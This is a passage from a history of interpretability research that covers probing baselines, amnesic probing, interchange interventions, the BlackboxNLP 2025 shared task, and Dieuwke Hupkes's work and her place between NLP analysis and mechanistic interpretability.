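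Researchers still use control tasks on much larger models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a version to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outscored the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

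### Does the network use it?

None of these measures shows that the network's output depends on the property. To test that, a researcher can remove the property and see what changes. The simplest kind of removal deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the classifier's weights:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

With the invented numbers from the earlier example, w = (2, −1) and h = (0.2, 0.6), this gives h′ = (0.28, 0.56). Now w · h′ = 0, so the classifier does no better than chance. If the network scores "were" over "was" by u · h with u = (1, 0), the score changes from 0.2 to 0.28, so the network was using that direction. If u = (1, 2), the score stays at 1.4, so the network was not using it. A new classifier may find the property along a different direction, so researchers repeat the step until no classifier beats the baseline.

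*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used removal to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. The accuracy of an ordinary probe did not correlate with a property's importance for the task. This is the most direct evidence against the last step of the inference, because it means a high probe score is a poor guide even to which properties matter more.

Removal has weaknesses too. Removing a property can also remove other information, and then the damage proves little about the property itself. Removal can also have no effect even when the network uses the property. Maxime Méloux and colleagues give a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A system copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit changes nothing because the other holds the same value, so a researcher who tested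 them one at a time would conclude that the system used neither. A clear effect is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

At the first workshop, Giulianelli and colleagues had presented a method that changes the property in the hidden state instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes interventions like theirs as powerful but hard to control, and removal as limited because it cannot show what the network would do if the property had a different value.

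### What belongs to the workshop

Most of these tests came from outside BlackboxNLP. Control tasks, description length and the mutual-information argument appeared at main conferences, and *Amnesic Probing* appeared in a journal. But the workshop's first edition had already addressed both questions before Hewitt and Liang published. Zhang and Bowman's result on untrained networks raised doubts about whether a successful probe shows that a network has learned something, and the intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

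Alishahi and colleagues, who organised the 2018 workshop, warned with Zhang and Bowman's result in mind that the classifier itself might be doing the learning. They reported that the field had no consensus on how to evaluate its methods, and that some authors had only checked whether their findings looked plausible. They noted that an explanation can seem reasonable to a person without being the real basis of the network's decision. They asked for quantitative evaluation, common benchmarks and shared tasks.

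The call for papers for BlackboxNLP 2019, the first edition that Hupkes helped to organise, listed "How do we know that the analysis is valid?" as a topic. Belinkov was the contact person, but the call does not show which of the four organisers wrote the question. The "shared interpretation mission" at the 2020 edition was an early step towards the common tasks that the 2018 organisers had wanted. At the same edition, Jaap Jumelet presented diagNNose, an open-source library for analysing neural network activations, which made methods like Hupkes's easier for others to apply.

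The 2020 proceedings also contain a paper by Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts that helped introduce the interchange intervention, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's internal state with the value that part takes on another input. In 2021 Jenny Kunz and Marco Kuhlmann returned to the question of what the probe itself learns. They tested probes on examples deliberately harder than those used in training, reasoning that a probe relying on shallow cues should then fail. Hupkes co-organised the workshop in both years but wrote neither paper.

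### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on interchange interventions, held five years after Geiger's paper. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

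In the first track, entrants looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. The organisers kept the circuit intact, gave everything outside it the values from a contrasting input, and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. A score of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model. The organisers tested nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarised the results in two ways. One score rewards circuits that produce the right answer, and it can exceed 1 if a circuit prefers that answer more strongly than the full model does. The other measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best result.

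Three teams submitted eight methods. A combination of four existing techniques scored 2.43 on the first measure for GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task, against 2.30 for the strongest baseline. The second measure left little room for improvement, since several baselines already scored 0.03 or below on some tasks. The entry that did best overall on that measure did badly for Llama on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 where the best baseline scored 0.09. Arad and Belinkov, two of the organisers, co-authored that entry. The organisers found no clear winner.

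In the second track, teams had to find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the continent of a city. Given "Paris is on the continent of", a method has to pick out the part of the hidden state that encodes the continent. The organisers replace that part with its value from another prompt, such as one about Tokyo, and check whether the model's answer changes to "Asia". One team entered two methods that added non-linear steps to the best baseline. For Llama, the simpler method raised average success from 75% to 84% on continents and from 58% to 70% on countries. On carrying the one in two-digit addition, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for the baseline.

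Arad and colleagues were cautious about these gains because a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including ones that the model doesn't contain. They compared this to the memorisation problem in probing. The more flexible of the two methods did about as well as the simpler one, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, but they still asked for more controls. Methods that intervene on the network still needed the kind of check that Hewitt and Liang had designed for probes.

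### Dead salmon and the 2026 challenge

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. Méloux and colleagues argue that research on interpreting AI has a similar weakness. They propose comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks, which turns Zhang and Bowman's baseline into a statistical test.

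They ran the test with 100 randomised copies of each model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers passed. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

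A third test gave a better result for probing. Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, so training had added some information about geography.

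The organisers of the 2026 workshop built a special track around these concerns. In the *Call for Papers*, they invited papers of up to six pages that reproduce known results, and encouraged authors to use random baselines and report effect sizes. For an accompanying Reproducibility Challenge, they asked entrants to strengthen a published paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, try the method on other models and tasks, or improve its evaluation. They welcomed negative results. Besides the dead-salmon paper, the organisers cited a 2025 study by Gerard Boxo and others on linear probes that rely on evidence in the text. Such a probe may seem to detect something hidden in the model when it is only picking up words in the prompt. Hupkes had no part in organising the 2025 shared task, the special track or the challenge.

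## Her place among interpretability researchers

Hupkes could have influenced other interpretability researchers through her collaborators, her ideas, or the contact the workshop created between separate research communities, and the evidence for each is different.

### Students and co-authors

Mario Giulianelli, first author of the 2018 best paper, organised the 2021 edition with Hupkes. Jaap Jumelet, who wrote about the word "any" with her in 2018, joined the organisers in 2023, after she had left. Both kept publishing with her. A paper by Jumelet, Hupkes and Zuidema received an honourable mention at the CoNLL conference in 2019, according to her homepage, and Giulianelli is the second author of her later review of generalisation research.

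It is less clear whether Hupkes supervised Giulianelli and Jumelet, who were students at the University of Amsterdam in 2018. In the acknowledgments of her dissertation, she thanks students there for "trusting me to supervise them", but does not name them. Giulianelli and Jumelet may well be among those she meant. There is no evidence that she recruited either of them as an organiser.

The dissertation names her supervisors, Willem Zuidema and Rens Bod. Hupkes once tried to drop Zuidema's course because she could not finish a programming assignment, but he persuaded her to stay. He later co-wrote the first diagnostic classifier papers with her and was an invited speaker at the 2021 workshop, which she helped organise. Zuidema therefore influenced her at least as much as she influenced him.

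The wider circle of researchers is also small. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP papers, lists a tutorial on interpreting Transformers on Willem Zuidema's page. He presented it with Michael Hanna and three people who have organised BlackboxNLP: Afra Alishahi, Jumelet and Hosein Mohebbi. In a group this close, co-authorship is weak evidence that one person brought another in.

### Why she studied the inside of networks

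Hupkes began her doctorate in 2015 planning to build a parser out of neural networks. She recalled in an interview with the University of Amsterdam that she decided this was overambitious "if we don't yet understand what neural models are doing", so she turned to interpretability.

Hupkes's larger aim was to learn about people. She set three conditions for a network that could help explain human language processing. It must share relevant features with the human system, it must behave like people in the ways being studied, and researchers must be able to find out how it does so. She argued that a network that matches people on subject-verb agreement explains very little if nobody can identify the mechanism. She preferred recurrent networks for this purpose because they process words in order, as people do, and thought Transformers were better suited to studying the structure of language itself.

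Proff (2020), in *Lightening up the black box*, describes a case where this approach produced a testable prediction about people. Hupkes and her colleagues had found that two units in an LSTM store whether a distant subject is singular or plural. With so few units, the network should struggle when one long-distance dependency sits inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". In a follow-up study, people made similar errors. This does not show that the brain has such units, because similar errors can have different causes.

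Hupkes also came to see a social use for interpretability, although she wrote that societal impact was "not my initial motivation". She and her colleagues had developed generalised contextual decomposition, which estimates how much each earlier word contributes to a prediction. They tried it on sentences such as "The father likes the woman because he/she", with 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns. The LSTM's prediction of "she" depended heavily on the female noun, while its prediction of "he" depended much less on the male one. The team traced this male default to constants in the output layer, which play the same role as b in the diagnostic classifier. Hupkes argued that researchers have to locate a bias like this before they can remove it.

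### From hidden states to generalisation

Her experiments also led her to ask how to tell whether a network has learned the intended rule. The GRUs in the arithmetic study had reached correct answers by a shortcut, so correct answers alone could not show this. One way to find out is to test the network on cases unlike those in its training data. Researchers call success on such cases generalisation.

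Hupkes co-wrote two papers on compositionality for the 2019 workshop. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. For one paper, Joris Baan and seven co-authors, including Hupkes, trained networks to apply several lookup tables in sequence. Some of the networks also received "attentive guidance", an extra training signal showing which part of the input mattered at each step.

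In her dissertation, Hupkes reports that the guided networks got 82% of sequences right on new combinations of tables. The researchers then replaced the component that reads the input with its counterpart from an unguided network, froze it and retrained the rest. Accuracy was only 17%, so the guidance had changed how the networks read their input. In another test, the researchers kept only the 5% of neurons with the largest weights. Accuracy fell to 12.4%, then rose to 92.5% after 20 further passes through the training data. A small group of neurons could therefore do the whole task, though retraining may have let them take over work that other neurons had done.

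In the second paper, Kris Korrel and others looked for similar solutions without the extra signal. Hupkes was still looking inside networks, but now to explain why some generalised and others did not.

Her dissertation also splits compositionality into five properties, each with its own test. The tests check, for example, whether a network can recombine familiar parts, handle inputs longer than those in its training data and cope with synonyms. The 2020 journal article on this work won the IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize in 2025, according to her homepage. The prize is good evidence that other researchers valued her work on generalisation.

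In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) extended the question to the whole field. They reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments and classified each experiment on five axes: its motivation, the type of generalisation it tests, how the test data differ from the training data, where that difference comes from, and at which stage of training or testing it occurs. The co-authors include Yanai Elazar and Naomi Saphra, who joined the BlackboxNLP organisers the same year.

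The third axis is defined in terms of p(x), the distribution of inputs, and p(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input. A covariate shift changes only p(x), as when a network trained on news articles is used to classify social media posts. A label shift changes p(y | x), so the same input has a different correct label, and a full shift changes both. The distinction matters because a network that handles unfamiliar inputs may still fail when the correct labels change.

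The five axes concern data, tests and the reasons for testing rather than a network's hidden states, so the taxonomy is a clear move away from the subject of her 2018 papers. It became the basis of a workshop series called GenBench. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2023) edited the *Proceedings of the 1st GenBench Workshop on (Benchmarking) Generalisation in NLP*, which contains 18 papers. That workshop met in Singapore on 6 December 2023, the day before BlackboxNLP met there. GenBench was held again in 2024, alongside EMNLP in Miami.

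### Her work at Meta

Hupkes joined Meta's research laboratory in Paris in December 2020. She has been a scholar of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, since October 2024. Her ELLIS profile still listed Meta as her employer in August 2026. The profile includes "Interpretability & Fairness" among her research areas.

Most of her recent work is about evaluation. She led the evaluations of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of language models, after pretraining, the initial stage in which models learn from large amounts of text. In July 2025 she discussed generalisation, robustness and model evaluation on a podcast, according to Women in AI Research's *All Episodes*. The latest news on her homepage is the prize from August 2025, for work from five years earlier.

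She was still working on interpretability in 2024, when she published a paper with Lucas Weber, Jumelet and Elia Bruni on interpreting language models through "task spaces", which map how a model relates different linguistic tasks to one another. They tested models of three sizes. According to the abstract, on the ACL Anthology's page *Dieuwke Hupkes*, larger models made better use of the structure that tasks have in common, and related tasks came to share more of a model's weights as pretraining went on. The paper combines her interests in interpretability and generalisation, since it studies generalisation by examining how models learn.

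### Two communities with one subject

While Hupkes was moving towards generalisation, a second group of researchers was starting to study the internal mechanisms of language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a history of this group and its relations with interpretability researchers in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both organised the 2022 workshop with Hupkes.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks. The term distinguished the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Some of the circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. NLP researchers had been publishing detailed analyses of such models since 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the arithmetic study by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as an early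 example.

The newcomers had a different culture. Many came from outside NLP or even machine learning, often because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Hupkes does not give this reason when she explains in her dissertation why interpretability matters. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, so many NLP researchers did not know about their work.

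When mechanistic papers began to appear at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that the work repeated theirs. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research on its topic. Researchers also gave different origins for activation patching, which is essentially the interchange intervention under another name. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited it to a 2022 paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use in neural networks to two 2020 papers, one of them Geiger's BlackboxNLP paper.

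Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". Whether Hupkes's work qualifies depends on which one a reader has in mind:

| Meaning | What it covers | Hupkes's work |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Arguably the interventions of 2018 and 2022; not diagnostic classifiers alone |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | All her studies of hidden states |
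| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that formed around the term | None |
| Broad cultural | All AI interpretability research | All her interpretability work |

Her work also anticipated later debates. Hupkes noted in her dissertation that a diagnostic classifier can only test a hypothesis the researcher already has. Mechanistic researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which address this limitation. These are small networks trained to break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. But a feature found this way may play no part in the network's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues as an early example of the causal check that such features need. This shows that the 2018 paper came first, but not that it influenced later researchers, who could have arrived at the same check without reading it.

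BlackboxNLP tried to bring the two groups together. For the 2022 edition, Hupkes and her co-organisers invited one of the newcomers, Catherine Olsson of Anthropic, to speak about induction heads. These are components of a Transformer that help it continue a repeated pattern. Given "A B A B A", they help the model find an earlier "A" and predict the "B" that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of attention, because it explained how pairs of components work together.

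The 2023 workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had tried to publish at academic conferences, but not at specialist NLP venues. One deterrent had been the ACL's restrictions on circulating papers before review, which it has since dropped.

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote from inside the NLP community and sorted researchers into the two camps by their networks and background, so their conclusion that the divide is mainly cultural is partly a product of their method. But they did get comments from Olah and Nanda as well as from Belinkov. They call Belinkov "a BlackBoxNLP founder" in a loose sense that would also include Hupkes, since both became organisers only for the second edition.

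According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers answered the charge of repetition by saying that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The paper also gives a more hopeful account of the clash, in which it led both groups to re-evaluate and combine their methods. Its history is less reliable. It says the NLP community grew out of the mechanistic work on images, but BlackboxNLP first met two years before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It also says both groups shared the goal of AI safety, which does not fit the reasons Hupkes gave for her own work.

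### How far analysis research has reached

The complaint that interpretability has little practical effect is older than this dispute. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested it in *From Insights to Actions* with a citation graph and a survey. They built the graph from the ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2018 and 2023, plus everything those papers cited or were cited by, for a total of 185,384 papers. They left BlackboxNLP out of the starting set, so their results describe the wider field and cannot measure the workshop's own impact.

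Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. To compare citations, Mosbach and colleagues calculated

P(citations of paper A > citations of paper B)

where A is a random paper from one area and B a random paper from another, published in the same year. A few famous papers can't distort this measure as they would an average. For 2023, an analysis paper had a 57.1% chance of beating a machine translation paper. Most citations of analysis papers came from outside the area, though this was also true of other areas. A classifier assigned many of the papers to areas, and its accuracy in recognising analysis papers was 78% on one test set and 88% on another, so small differences are uncertain.

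The survey had 138 respondents, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis. Of those who did not, 60% said that such research gave them ideas, and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. Most respondents believed that progress in NLP would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. Those who worked on it rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, and 41% of respondents were doctoral students, so the results may overstate the research's importance to the field.

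Probing, which Hupkes helped to establish, featured in 24% of the papers that respondents named as influences on their work. There was less evidence that analysis research had influenced the most prominent systems. Mosbach and colleagues examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability and analysis, most of which introduced popular datasets, models and methods. Semantic Scholar, the database they used, rated 22 as highly influenced by at least one analysis paper and the other 28 as not highly influenced by any.
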